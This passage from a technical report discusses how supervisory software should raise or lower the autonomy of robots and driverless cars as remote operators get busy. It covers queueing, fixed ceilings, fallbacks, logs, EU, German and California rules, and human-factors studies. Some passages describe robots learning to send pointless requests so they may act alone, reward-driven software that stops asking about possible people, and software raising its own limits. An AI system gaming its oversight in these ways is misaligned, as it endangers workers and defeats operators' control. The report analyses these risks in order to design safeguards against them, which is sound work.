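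The number of cars an operator can help also depends on the type of help. Tesla told the senator that its operators can take control of a car and drive it remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. Remote driving occupies an operator for the whole manoeuvre, so the same staff can help fewer cars. It also needs a fast connection. Waymo's signals take about 150 milliseconds one way to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. Such delays hardly matter when a car is waiting for an answer, but the report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

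More staff would not prevent wrong answers. According to the senator's report, a federal investigation found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The car could in principle have rejected the agent's advice.

Waymo's fleet has grown since February to about 4,000 cars, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). The article attributes the plan for 20,000 to people who spoke to the news site Semafor. With 20,000 cars, Waymo would need about 470 agents on duty to keep February's ratio of cars to agents. To manage with 70 agents, it would have to cut requests per car by 85%, assuming that answers take as long as before.

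### Putting requests in order

The inspection site can answer its most urgent requests much sooner without hiring anyone, and the others will take only slightly longer. Suppose that 6 of the 48 requests an hour are urgent and that the operator always takes these next, after finishing the current one. Standard queueing formulas then give an average time to answer of 1.9 minutes for urgent requests, instead of 5, and 5.4 minutes for the others. With 54 requests an hour, urgent ones take 2 minutes and the rest take 11.

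Answering urgent requests first works only while few requests are urgent. If a leak makes 30 of the 48 requests urgent, response time rises to 2.6 minutes for those and 9 minutes for the rest. If all 20 robots report the same leak with top priority, the ordering has no effect.

The order in which an operator answers requests should depend on both their urgency and the time each answer takes. Suppose request A loses 6 points of value a minute and takes three minutes to answer, while request B loses 4 points a minute and takes one. Answering A first loses 6 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 34 points, and answering B first loses 4 × 1 + 6 × 4 = 28. The rule is to divide each request's loss per minute by the minutes needed to answer it and start with the highest result. Otherwise, the operator would deal with the most urgent request while several quick ones expired.

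A robot that blocks others should be higher in the queue than its own task justifies, because one answer frees them all. The ordering software can add the blocked robots' losses to those of the robot blocking them. It should also move requests up as they get older, or a steady supply of urgent ones could keep a less urgent request waiting all day. Waymo told San Francisco's supervisors that it was creating a kind of triage system for operational problems, but SFCTA's account doesn't describe how it ranks requests.

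### Assigning operators to robots

If the site doubles to 40 robots and hires a second operator, each operator can look after 20 robots, or both can take requests from a shared queue. If each group of 20 robots sends 48 requests an hour, the average response time stays at 5 minutes with separate queues but falls to 2.8 minutes with a shared queue, because neither operator sits idle while the other has robots waiting.

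With a shared queue, operators may need extra time to get oriented before they answer. An operator new to robot 7 has to find out that it is behind the tank and has a sticky wheel, which someone who has followed the same robots all morning already knows. If that adds six seconds to each answer, the shared queue loses its entire advantage and the response time returns to 5 minutes. *FleetScape* allowed five seconds for a pilot to grasp a drone's situation. A site should measure how long its operators take to get oriented before it merges the queues. It could also keep fixed assignments on ordinary days and let a free operator help only when the other has more than, say, three requests waiting.

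Using specialist operators involves a similar trade-off. A separate team for collisions can handle them better and keeps one long call from delaying dozens of short questions. But its members may be idle while the general queue overflows, unless they can also answer ordinary requests.

### Learning from each answer

An operator's answer can help beyond the present problem if the robots learn from it. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) study this in *Fleet-DAgger*, where many robots share a few human supervisors and one control program, which improves with each intervention. They propose measuring return on human effort, which relates the fleet's total reward to the human time spent. At each step, their software ranks the robots and assigns people to those at the top. Their preferred ranking puts robots that have violated a constraint first, followed by those in which the program is uncertain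 and those likely to fail.

In simulations with 100 robots, this method achieved up to 8.8 times the return on human effort of the comparison methods. The researchers also tested it with two remote operators and four real robot arms pushing blocks. A successor, *IIFL* (2023), handles supervisors who solve the same task in different ways, and reports a return 4.5 times as high as its comparison methods in block pushing with real robots. Both results concern learning a task, and neither shows how long an urgent request would wait.

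The best queue for learning can be the wrong one for safety. *Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023) describes a system in which robots do the easy parts of a task alone and queue for a person to demonstrate the hard parts. To keep that person busy, the fleet needs at least

1 + (demonstrations the person completes per hour) / (demonstrations each robot sets up per hour)

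robots. If the person completes 60 an hour and each robot sets up 10, that makes seven robots. In a laboratory, waiting robots cost little and an idle expert costs a lot, so a permanent queue is desirable. At the inspection site, an operator with no spare time has no capacity for a leak.

Maximizing return on human effort can also lead a fleet to ask too few questions. If the reward leaves out rare accidents, a program that stops asking about unidentified objects saves operator time and scores better, even though one of those objects could be a person. Designers have to require these questions, however much operator time they take.

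Even successful learning can make the site more fragile. Suppose the robots learn enough to halve their requests, from 2.4 to 1.2 an hour each, so the managers give the operator 40 robots instead of 20. The operator still gets 48 requests an hour and still takes 5 minutes to respond on average. But when a burst pipe fills the plant with steam, all 40 robots ask for help at once, and the last one waits 40 minutes instead of 20.

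## Which limits may change and which must stay fixed

To reduce the operator's workload, Rule 2 lets robots at the inspection site ask for help less often on high-priority tasks once more than three requests are waiting. The strongest objection to such rules is that they give robots the most freedom when the operator is watching them least.

Suppose a robot that passes unidentified objects makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 passes, and an attentive operator catches nine out of ten of these mistakes, so one pass in 10,000 goes wrong. If the operator is too busy to look, the rate rises to one in 1,000. But the steam that filled the operator's queue has also fogged the cameras, so the robot makes ten times as many mistakes and one pass in 100 goes wrong. The rate has risen a hundredfold, while an engineer who had tested the robots only in clear air would have expected it to rise tenfold.

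Under rule 2, the robots also influence whether they may act alone, because their requests count towards the queue. Software that learns to finish tasks quickly could discover that asking a few pointless questions reduces delays. An operator tired of the questions could also let the robots act alone by leaving four unanswered.

Designers can answer the objection by reducing the operator's workload, by loosening limits only for actions the robot performs reliably, or by accepting the risk because stopping the robot is also dangerous.

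### Shedding load before loosening limits

When an operator is overloaded, the software can reduce the number of requests without giving the robots wider permissions. With 54 requests an hour, the simple queueing formula gives a response time of 10 minutes. If the software pauses 5 of the 20 robots, the others send 40.5 requests an hour and the response time falls to about 3 minutes. Slowing all 20 robots by a quarter has the same effect, assuming that they meet obstacles in proportion to the distance they cover. Pausing is better when a few robots have urgent work, because those robots can continue at full speed, but slowing gives every robot more time to detect a person.

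Load shedding works if the paused tasks can wait and the robots have somewhere safe to wait, which is usually true of routine gauge readings. It works less well against a sudden burst of requests, because pausing robots stops new requests but doesn't answer those already in the queue. If 20 requests are waiting, one operator needs 20 minutes to answer them. If a second operator logs in after 10 minutes, the total falls to 15. On-call staff are therefore useful in a long power cut but may come too late if leaking gas will reach a furnace in 12 minutes. Most requests during a leak may also concern the leak itself, so there are few other tasks to pause.

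The software should try shedding load first, even when that isn't enough, because someone can restart a paused inspection round at any time but nobody can undo a collision.

### Loosening only what the robot does reliably

A robot that has shown it can do a task alone may not need the operator's attention. The evidence has to come from the conditions in which the looser rule will apply, so even 300 successes in clear air are poor evidence of how the robot will perform in steam. The site could collect better evidence in exercises where engineers fog the cameras, fill the queue with simulated requests and let the robots deal with tarpaulins and dummies while nobody answers their requests.

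A robot that is safe enough to act alone when nobody is watching may still have good reason to ask the operator on a quiet night. In the example above, asking takes a minute of the operator's time and reduces dangerous mistakes from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. The operator can spare that minute on a quiet night, but when five other requests are waiting, it delays all five answers. A limit that depends on workload is reasonable if the site would accept one mistake in 1,000 with no supervision and treats the operator's check as an extra. If the site wouldn't accept that rate, a busy operator is not a reason to let the robot act alone.

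Designers should decide what each robot may do with nobody watching, and let workload change the limits only within that range. The range will usually include skipping a gauge or taking a longer route, but it will not include pushing an unidentified object aside. Competence-aware systems can represent these bounds as fixed entries in the autonomy profile κ. Gated exploration needs the operator's consent, which the site should ask for when the operator has time to look at the robot's record, since an overloaded operator may agree just to shorten the queue.

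### Accepting the risk because stopping is dangerous

Sometimes the task can't wait and the robot has no track record in the current conditions. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the robot injures someone by passing the object, and a one in 50 chance that the delay leads to an explosion that injures someone. If the injuries would be equally severe, continuing is 20 times safer than waiting. If the cameras are fogged, the chance of injuring someone by passing the object rises to one in 100, and continuing is only twice as safe. Both probabilities are rough estimates that could easily be wrong by more than a factor of two, so the comparison no longer shows which choice is safer.

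Designers who weigh the danger of stopping the robot also have to consider the alternatives. The operator might send another robot, use the fixed gas sensors or shut off the supply from the control room. If designers leave these out, they will overestimate the danger of stopping. That danger can justify a looser limit only for the robot doing the urgent task. An undetected leak does not justify letting a robot at the other end of the site pass unidentified objects on its gauge round.

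This reply can excuse almost anything, because stopping nearly always has some disadvantage. It is acceptable only if the site's managers have listed the actions and conditions beforehand. An overloaded operator has no time to compare the risks, and software can compare only those that somebody has given it.

At the inspection site, the engineers could replace the queue condition in rule 2 with the alarm from the fixed gas sensors. The robots would then get the wider permission because a leak makes waiting dangerous, and neither the robots nor the operator could trigger that permission by sending or ignoring questions.

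### Ceilings that the adjusting software cannot raise

A ceiling is the highest level of autonomy that a robot may ever have for a given action, whatever the software calculates. If software selects the level, the robot should apply

level in force = min(level selected, ceiling for the action, highest level the sensor checks allow)

where the levels run from 1, at which the human acts, to 4, at which no human takes part. Suppose the software selects level 4 because the operator is busy. The ceiling for passing an object is 4, but the camera has failed its self-test, which limits the robot to 2, so the robot asks. For moving the object, the ceiling is 2 even with a perfect camera.

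The strictest level isn't always the safest if nobody answers, so every ceiling below level 3 needs a fallback.

The adjusting software should be able to read the ceilings but not change them. Otherwise it could remove a limit by its own calculation, as Kaa could with the closure of a burning area. A separate component, such as the guards in KAoS, can hold the ceilings and check every command against them. Raising a ceiling should require someone other than the operator on duty, who has the most to gain from a looser limit when the queue is longest.

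A ceiling on each robot's autonomy does not limit the fleet's combined risk. If steam loosens the limits of all 20 robots and each passes five objects, with a one in 100 chance of a dangerous mistake per object, the expected number of dangerous mistakes is one. If only three robots may pass objects alone at the same time, the expected number falls to 0.15. Limiting how many robots may act alone at once is crude, but it still works if the engineers have misjudged how reliable each robot is.

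### Testing the fallback under the failure that triggers it

The ceilings work only if the robot can carry out its fallback. Engineers usually choose a fallback to suit the place, such as driving to the next landing instead of stopping on a stairway, but they also have to check that it will work after the failure that triggers it. A robot that withdraws because its camera has failed can't use the camera to find the landing. It might follow the wall with its laser scanner, and if steam blocks the scanner too, it might have to stop and sound its beeper. For each failure, engineers should list which sensors, motors and radio links still work and make sure that at least one fallback needs only those.

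Tests should also cover the whole fleet at once. A refuge by the loading door may have room for one robot but not for 20, and a queue in front of the door blocks an escape route. They should include low batteries too, because a robot that has waited half an hour for an answer may lack the charge to withdraw.

### Tightening quickly and loosening slowly

A robot should lose a permission after one bad reading but regain it only after several good ones. Suppose a dirty camera passes its self-test by mistake one time in ten, and the robot runs the test every ten seconds. If a single pass restored the permission, the robot would have a 47% chance of wrongly regaining it within a minute. If it needed six passes in a row, the chance of a dirty camera passing any given six tests in a row would be one in a million, and a robot with a clean camera would wait only a minute.

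That figure assumes the errors are independent. If the self-test misses a thin film of oil once, it will probably miss it every time, so somebody should also look at the lens after a failed test.

Even if the software loosens the robot's limits slowly, it can help an overloaded operator immediately by pausing routine rounds and holding back minor messages while it checks whether wider permissions are justified.

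Tightening a limit quickly can cause problems. A robot that is halfway past an object when its camera fails may be in the worst place to stop, so the new limit should apply from the next point where the robot can stop safely. If the limit tightens for a dozen robots at once and each requests approval, the operator's workload suddenly increases. In that case, the robots should go straight to their fallback and send one joint message.

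### Expiry and records

Temporary permissions tend to stay in force after the reason for them has ended. Kaa reinstates the duty to beep when the beeper works again, but if nobody reports the repair, the exception could last for months. Every temporary permission should therefore have both an expiry time and an end condition, and should end at whichever comes first. The robot has to keep the time itself, because a cancellation may not reach it in an area without radio contact. Renewal should require fresh evidence, such as a new gas reading, because automatic renewal would defeat the purpose of the expiry time.

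The system should record each change in enough detail for someone to reconstruct the decision. An entry might show that rule 2 switched robot 7 from asking to acting alone for unidentified objects at 14:07:32, with the permission due to end at 14:22:32. It would also show that the gas alarm was on and that the camera had passed its test 4 seconds earlier. Each entry should include the rule's version number, so that if robots with dirty cameras started to pass objects without asking, an investigator could trace the problem to the January edit of rule 2 within minutes.

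The log should also record changes that a ceiling blocked. If the same ceiling blocks the software 40 times in a week, either the ceiling is too low for normal work or the software is misjudging the situation, and the engineers should find out which before anyone raises the ceiling.

### When a signal is missing or false

Limits that depend on measurements must also work when the measurements are wrong or missing. If the workload signal is missing, software that assumes the operator is free can leave robots waiting for answers that never come, while software that assumes the operator is overloaded can loosen limits without a reason. It is safer to assume that nobody is watching, and not to give the robots more autonomy because of that assumption.

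| What goes wrong | Dangerous reaction | Safer reaction |
|---|---|---|
| The workload signal stops | Treat this as overload and loosen limits | Loosen nothing, and assume that nobody is watching |
| The workload signal is stuck at "overloaded" | Keep temporary permissions in force | Let them expire, and compare the signal with the operator's recent activity |
| The workload signal is stuck at "free" | Keep waiting for answers | Use the fallback after the deadline |
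| The camera's self-test stops reporting | Rely on the last good result | Treat the camera as failed after two missed tests |
| The self-test passes a dirty camera | Let the robot act alone | Compare the camera with the laser scanner and stop if they disagree |
| The link to the operator fails | Continue as if someone were supervising | End every permission that depends on supervision, and use the fallback |

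A frozen signal is harder to detect than a missing one because the software still receives a plausible number. Each reading should include the time it was taken so that the software can reject old readings.

An attacker could also falsify the signals, for example by flooding the queue with fake requests. If the ceilings allow only what the site would accept without supervision, false signals cannot give the robots any freedom that the site considers unsafe. The attacker could still fake sensor failures to stop the whole fleet, which is dangerous if robots stop in an escape route. People on site therefore need a way to move a stopped robot by hand.

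### A safety case for every reachable combination

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If a robot's limits are fixed, engineers can test one configuration and argue from the results. Changing limits create many more configurations. If each of six actions can have three levels, one robot has 3⁶ = 729 combinations, and 20 robots together have about 10⁵⁷, which is too many to test.

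Testing the strictest and loosest combinations of limits doesn't cover the ones in between. Suppose two robots meet in a narrow passage. If both may act alone, one backs out. If both must ask, the operator sees the two requests and resolves them. But if one must ask and the other may act alone, the second can get stuck behind the first until the operator answers the first robot's request, and it might not alert the operator because it has no request of its own to make.

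Designers can make the problem manageable by giving up some flexibility. The site could use four named sets of limits, for routine work, a busy operator, a leak and a damaged robot, instead of setting every action separately. If the robots are interchangeable, there are then 1,771 ways to distribute 20 of them among the four sets, few enough for engineers to simulate. Engineers also have to test the 12 changes from one set to another, because a robot can be safe before and after a change and still do something dangerous during it.

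Software can search for combinations that should never occur. It starts from normal operation, applies every event on a list, such as an alarm, a failed self-test, a lost link or an expired permission, and records each resulting combination. It then checks whether any of them lets a robot with a failed camera pass objects alone. This search would have caught the January edit before it took effect, provided the site repeated it after every rule change. If the list leaves out steam, the search will miss the combinations that steam produces.

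Regulators require parts of such an argument. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, Regulation 2023/1230, covers machines whose behaviour evolves and that work at varying levels of autonomy. Manufacturers must assess the hazards they can foresee from the intended evolution, as well as the risks from machines that work together as a whole. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to describe a safety case that addresses functional safety, the intended function, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and operations. To change the approved operating parameters, the maker of an ordinary driverless car must update the safety case and drive at least 25,000 test miles, compared with 50,000 for the original permit. That procedure suits occasional changes. If a limit changes by the hour, the original safety case has to cover the limit's whole range.

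### What European law fixes

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires designers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must match the risks, the system's level of autonomy and its context of use. This allows limits to change, as long as the oversight changes with them. A robot that gains autonomy in a more dangerous situation would need oversight suited to the greater autonomy and the greater danger, which an overloaded operator may be unable to provide.

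The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the safety laws in its Annex I. The regulation also changed how the requirements apply to machinery. As a Northern Ireland Assembly document explains, the Act would have applied directly to high-risk AI in machines, but its requirements will now become part of the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add them through additional acts, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

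Whether this will cover software that adjusts autonomy limits may depend on how the manufacturer describes the software. Under the recitals of the European Union's amending law, a function counts as a safety function only if the purpose the provider sets for it is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that serves only efficiency, convenience or user assistance doesn't count. A manufacturer could present a workload estimator as a way to save the operator's time, even though the same software determines when a robot may pass a possible casualty without asking.

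The Machinery Regulation's own rules leave less room for this. They apply from January 2027 and cover control systems whether or not these contain AI. The manufacturer must establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. The control system must also keep machines with varying levels of autonomy within their defined task and movement space. Software like Kaa could still choose among options within these limits, but it probably couldn't lawfully send a robot out without a warning because a calculation favoured that.

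Several of the regulation's other requirements correspond to the design rules above:

- A machine must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration, whether or not they were legitimate.
- If software performs a safety function in a machine with varying autonomy, the machine must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions. The data must remain available for one year.
- The failure of a wireless connection must not lead to a hazardous situation.
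- Nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command.

For autonomous mobile machinery, which includes robots that drive themselves around a site, the regulation describes a supervisory function. This is a remote link that gives a person information and alerts without requiring them to watch all the time. The supervisor may use it only to stop or start the machine or to move it to a safe position and state. They may do so only when they can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or on a screen, and the protective devices are working. The machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function isn't active.

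At the inspection site, approving a robot's plan to pass an object would probably count as a remote start, though this section of the regulation doesn't mention approvals. If so, the operator would have to see the aisle before approving the plan. Software that lets an operator approve five requests from a text list, without pictures, would probably not meet that requirement. Read literally, the requirement also applies to remote stopping, so an operator without a picture might be unable to stop the robot remotely. The regulation separately requires an emergency stop that works at all times in every operating mode.

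The robot must also perform its safety functions by itself when carrying out a supervisor's order. It must work in an enclosed, protected zone or be able to detect nearby people, domestic animals and other obstacles, or both if the risk assessment requires it. There should therefore be another safeguard if an operator mistakes a collapsed worker for a tarpaulin and presses start.

### Releases in Germany and remote assistance in California

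Under German law, a driverless vehicle on a public road must stop and propose a manoeuvre if it can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for instance by crossing a solid line to pass a parked lorry. A person whom the law calls the technical supervisor assesses the proposal and must approve it before the vehicle proceeds, as the Bundesrat's *Drucksache 430/21* (2021) sets out. The vehicle's data must be good enough for the supervisor to judge the situation. In this report's terms, such manoeuvres have a fixed ceiling at level 2, even when many requests are waiting.

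The law also defines a fallback called the minimal-risk condition, in which the vehicle stops in the safest possible place. Either the vehicle or its technical supervisor can initiate the stop, according to the Bundestag's *Drucksache 19/29875*. The vehicle must also enter this condition if its radio link breaks or somebody gains unauthorised access to the link, so a lost or compromised connection can only tighten the limit on what the vehicle may do alone.

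The operating regulation, which Verkehrslexikon reproduces as amended in May 2026, requires approval of both the vehicle and the areas where it may drive. The technical supervisor can also carry legal responsibility, and a 2026 research paper for the Bundestag discusses the supervisor as a new party that could be held liable.

California likewise fixes where a car may drive itself. Its deployment rules require manufacturers to certify that their cars cannot drive autonomously outside the approved operational design domain, meaning the roads and conditions they were designed for. Companies that remotely support deployed cars must meet the same requirements for remote drivers and assistants as companies that are still testing. The California DMV summarises these requirements as licence qualifications, permits and training. Its summary lists a time limit for answering first responders but none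 for answering a car that has asked for help.

After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo changed its own rules for when its cars ask for confirmation at dark traffic signals. A company in Germany couldn't drop the approval step for rule-breaking manoeuvres, because the law requires it. The German approach is more predictable, but companies can't relax it if hundreds of vehicles need approval at once.

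California's new rules let officials tighten limits from outside the company. Local emergency officials can declare a zone off limits to driverless cars, and companies must direct their fleets to leave it within two minutes of the message. Cars outside the zone may not enter until the incident ends. The DMV can also restrict where, how fast and in what weather a company's cars drive. Officials can use these powers even if the company hasn't noticed that its own staff are overloaded. But a car waiting for an answer from remote staff may not be able to leave within minutes, so the order works only if cars can leave without asking. Some of the rules took effect when the state adopted them in April 2026, and others follow in stages.

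### Defence against attacks that leave no time to ask

US military policy makes an exception for some cases in which waiting is dangerous. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most autonomous weapons need a senior review, but the directive exempts certain operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks, as long as they don't select people as targets. The Patriot air-defence system shows how such an arrangement can fail. During the Iraq war in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot software had used overly broad criteria and classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type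 that homes in on radar. The aircraft's identification signal was not working, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. In 2005, a US Defense Science Board task force reported that the system's operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. This protocol suited a heavy missile attack, but the batteries engaged only nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The task force recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training to make this possible.

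## What changing limits ask of the people who supervise

If software allows robot 7 to pass unidentified objects alone from 14:07:32, an investigator can read that in the log next month, but the operator has to know within seconds. Otherwise the operator will keep supervising the robot as if the old limit still applied.

For each robot, the operator needs to know its current level of autonomy, why that level last changed and what they are now expected to do. Designers easily forget the last of these. An accurate label such as "Level 3" doesn't remind a busy operator that the robot will carry on if they do nothing. The screen could instead show "Passes objects without asking until 14:22. Stop it if you see a person." Operators need the reason for a change so that they know what would reverse it. If a robot lost a permission because its camera failed, somebody has to wipe the lens, but no one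 has to act if it lost the permission because the gas alarm ended.

A supervisor of 20 robots with six actions each would have to keep track of 120 settings, which is more than anyone can remember. If the site uses four named sets of limits, the screen needs only one label per robot. It can also show the 16 robots on routine work as a single group, so that the three searching for a leak and the damaged one stand out.

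### When the operator has the wrong level in mind

Mode confusion means a person believes a machine is in one mode when it is in another. Suppose a robot asks to pass an object, and the operator sees what looks like a boot in the picture. The operator leaves the request unanswered and phones for help, knowing the robot will stay where it is. While the phone is ringing, the gas alarm goes off and the robot gets permission to pass objects alone. Leaving the request unanswered was right under the old limit, but now it lets the robot drive on.

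Planned changes should cause less confusion, because the operator can learn the plan beforehand. In *An assigned responsibility system for robotic teleoperation control*, Small, Lee and Mann (2018) tested such plans with 20 people, who had to get a robot to close four valves in a given order. In the mixed plan, the operator set waypoints for the robot to drive to, then steered it into position at the valve while the software highlighted the valve in the video. As soon as the software registered this step as complete, it took over and closed the valve.

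The software often took over before operators were happy with the robot's position. It then locked them out, and they had to watch the arm struggle from a poor starting point. Some became so frustrated that they hid the valve from the robot's camera until they had finished. Small and colleagues ask whether automatic changes could catch operators unaware, but they didn't measure awareness. The operators who hid the valve evidently understood what would happen next but had no other way to delay it. Small and colleagues suggest letting operators report when they are ready.

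| Who controlled the robot | Average time | Valves not closed properly | Workload (NASA-TLX) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, with an ordinary remote control | 236 s | 0% | 46.4 |
| Operator, with software tracking progress | 180 s | 1.25% | 40.2 |
| Operator and software, by plan | 174 s | 15% | 37.7 |
| Software | 105 s | 18.75% | 22.0 |

The first two rows show how much information alone can help. The operator did all the driving and gripping in both, but in one the tracking software measured the strain on the robot's wrist and could report when a valve was shut. Without that report, people tested the valve repeatedly until they were satisfied it was closed. Knowing the state of the task saved 56 seconds, while handing part of the work to the software saved only another 6 and led to many more failures. Better automation would change the results in the last two rows, since many of the failures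 came from errors in the robot's map.

### Who should switch between remote control and autonomy

In simulated trials for his thesis, *Flexible Robotic Control via Co-operation Between an Operator and an AI-Based Control*, Chiou (2017) found that people got a robot through a maze faster when they could switch between remote control and autonomy than when they had to use only one. People differed widely in how they used the switch. One person switched 37 times, briefly taking the controls wherever he thought the robot was doing badly, such as at sharp corners.

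Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, then gave software the same power to switch. Their software calculates how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal if nothing unexpected were in the way, and subtracts its actual speed. It smooths this error so that a brief hesitation doesn't count:

smoothed error = 0.06 × newest error + 0.94 × previous smoothed error

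In the first version, the software changed the level whenever the smoothed error exceeded 0.07 metres per second, regardless of who was driving. If a robot moving at the right speed suddenly gets stuck, the error jumps to its maximum of 0.1, and the smoothed error passes the threshold after 20 readings. The researchers chose both numbers by replaying earlier trials and looking for the values that best reproduced when people had switched.

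This version switched far too often in a pilot test. The researchers replaced the single threshold with overlapping ranges for small, medium and large errors. They also barred the software from switching while the robot is reversing, because somebody is probably freeing it from a corner, even though it is making no progress.

In the first full experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through the maze and back. In one area, artificial noise disturbed the robot's laser scanner, which made autonomous driving worse. In another, the operator had to compare pictures of rotated objects, which made remote control worse. Whenever the software switched modes, it set off an alarm sound, a spoken announcement and a message on the screen. In the second experiment, 12 people used a real robot to search three areas of a university building for hazard signs and for stuffed animals that stood in for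 victims. A box blocked part of a doorway, shiny surfaces interfered with the scanner and the wireless connection was weak in one office.

| Experiment | Who could switch | Time | Workload (NASA-TLX) | Switches per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot | Operator | 419 s | 43.6 | 10.4 |
| Simulated robot | Software | 392 s | 28.9 | 3.1 |
| Simulated robot | Both | 374 s | 33.2 | 13.6, of which 1.3 by software |
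| Real robot | Nobody (remote control only) | 366 s | 38.9 | None |
| Real robot | Operator | 328 s | 25.9 | 9.1 |
| Real robot | Both | 350 s | 29.9 | 15.1, of which 3.4 by software |

The simulation seems to favour shared initiative, but the figures for operator-only switching came from the same people's runs seven months earlier. Their practice since then could account for some or all of the improvement. The much lower workload when only the software could switch is more interesting, because operators in that condition made no decisions about switching. One participant in the simulation said, "even if I completely neglect the robot, at least it will do something meaningful."

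With the real robot, the order of conditions was balanced, and the advantage disappeared. Operators who could switch themselves were clearly faster than those limited to remote control. Speed under shared initiative fell between the two and did not differ reliably from either.

Chiou and colleagues attribute this mainly to conflicts over control. If an operator drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, the robot stopped approaching its programmed goal, so the software switched to autonomy. The operator then switched back. When both could switch, operators made about 2.6 more switches per run than when only they could, and the software made 3.4. These figures are consistent with operators reversing most of the software's switches, but the researchers didn't count reversals. Runs in which the software switched more often also took longer, but that could be because it switched more often when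 operators were already struggling.

The alarm and the announcement made it clear who was in control, but operators still fought the software for control because the two were working towards different goals. A designer could reduce such conflicts by letting the operator tell the software about a new goal, or by having the software infer it. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, 2022) takes the second approach, using a switcher that considers the operator's state and intentions. In simulation, it caused fewer conflicts and collisions than Chiou and colleagues' version.

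An inspection site could avoid many conflicts more simply by having the software leave a robot alone from the moment the operator touches its controls until the operator hands it back or has not used it for a set time. This wouldn't help an operator who is driving the robot into danger, so a separate collision safeguard should stay active.

### More automation, slower recovery

As automation takes over more of a task, routine performance improves and workload falls, but people know less about what is going on and do worse when the automation fails. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) summarise this pattern in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, and Onnasch and colleagues examined it in a meta-analysis of earlier experiments. Researchers call it the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder, though some experiments don't show it.

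The kind of work that automation takes over matters as well as the amount. When software only highlights an obstacle, the operator still has to judge it and steer. But if the software also steers around obstacles, the operator has nothing to do until it makes a mistake, and by then they may not have looked at the robot's aisle for an hour.

Griffiths and colleagues tested this with 204 students in simulated air traffic control. For half, the software highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether the aircraft would come too close. For the other half, the software resolved the conflicts itself. In both groups, the software missed 6 of 30 conflicts, which the students then had to find and resolve.

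Students with the more automated version resolved the missed conflicts 12.1 seconds later on average. A robot moving at half a metre per second covers about six metres in that time. The groups didn't differ reliably in how many of these conflicts they resolved or in workload, though workload tended to be lower with more automation. The delay could be longer at a real site, because failures are much rarer than one in five and an operator who hasn't seen one for months has little reason to look for the next.

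The simulation paused every three minutes so that the students could rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. Students were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict for each point their workload rating rose above their own average, and 1.4 times less likely for each point their fatigue rating did. This strengthens the objection to loosening robots' limits when the operator is busy.

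The evidence is not settled, though. An earlier study by the same group found no effect of workload, and the new study did not replicate its findings on trust and fatigue. All the participants were students doing a simplified task. Griffiths and colleagues want tests with experts and more realistic simulations before anyone draws firm conclusions about which states predict a poor recovery.

### Whether manual work or adaptive levels help

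Regular manual work addresses only part of the problem. An operator who steers a robot down the stairs every week will remain able to do it, but may still not know that robot 7 is currently behind the tank with a sticky wheel. To know this, they need either continuous involvement with the robot or a quick summary when they take over.

Small and colleagues discuss keeping the operator involved by running the robot at a lower level of autonomy, but that increases workload. Their own approach is to notify operators in advance when the software will need them, so they can take breaks, and then show them what has happened and what comes next. This should work well for a planned transfer, but it is less helpful after an unexpected failure because the software may have misunderstood the situation it has to summarize.

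Adaptive levels could reduce the loss if the software gave people more to do in quiet periods and less in busy ones. Griffiths and colleagues consider this promising but didn't test it, because each of their students worked with one version throughout. Raising the level of autonomy for a busy operator may lower their workload, which should help them notice failures, but it also takes them further from the task and may slow their response. The students' workload, fatigue and trust predicted their performance about equally well with either version of the automation, so the study gives no grounds for changing the level in response to one of these states in particular.

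The inspection site could try a modest version in which, on quiet shifts, the operator drives one robot through part of its round by remote control, choosing a different part of the plant each time. This gives an underloaded operator something useful to do and refreshes their knowledge of the site. The operator shouldn't drive near fragile equipment, because in Small and colleagues' experiment the robot collided more often when people drove it than when software did. The site should compare recovery times in drills before and after the change, since nobody has shown that an hour of manual driving shortens a takeover the following week.

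### Trust that fits the robot's record

After the 2011 tsunami, workers at the Fukushima power plant steered robots through the damaged buildings for hours in protective suits, with only brief training. Chiou and colleagues recount that some of these robots could have done part of the work autonomously, but the people in charge didn't trust them enough to use those functions. When operators trust a robot too little, they do work that it could have done, often in harsh conditions. They can also trust it so much that they stop checking what it does, as Patriot operators had learned to do.

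Personal experience is a poor guide to how much to trust a robot. If a robot makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 passes, an operator who watches 100 passes has a 90% chance of seeing none. If steam raises the rate to one in 100, that chance is still 37%. Two operators can therefore form the same impression of the robot even if only one of them watched it work in steam. The site has the full record and should show it to operators by action and condition, for example "passing objects in steam: 3 mistakes in 240 tests", so that they don't form one opinion about everything the robot does.

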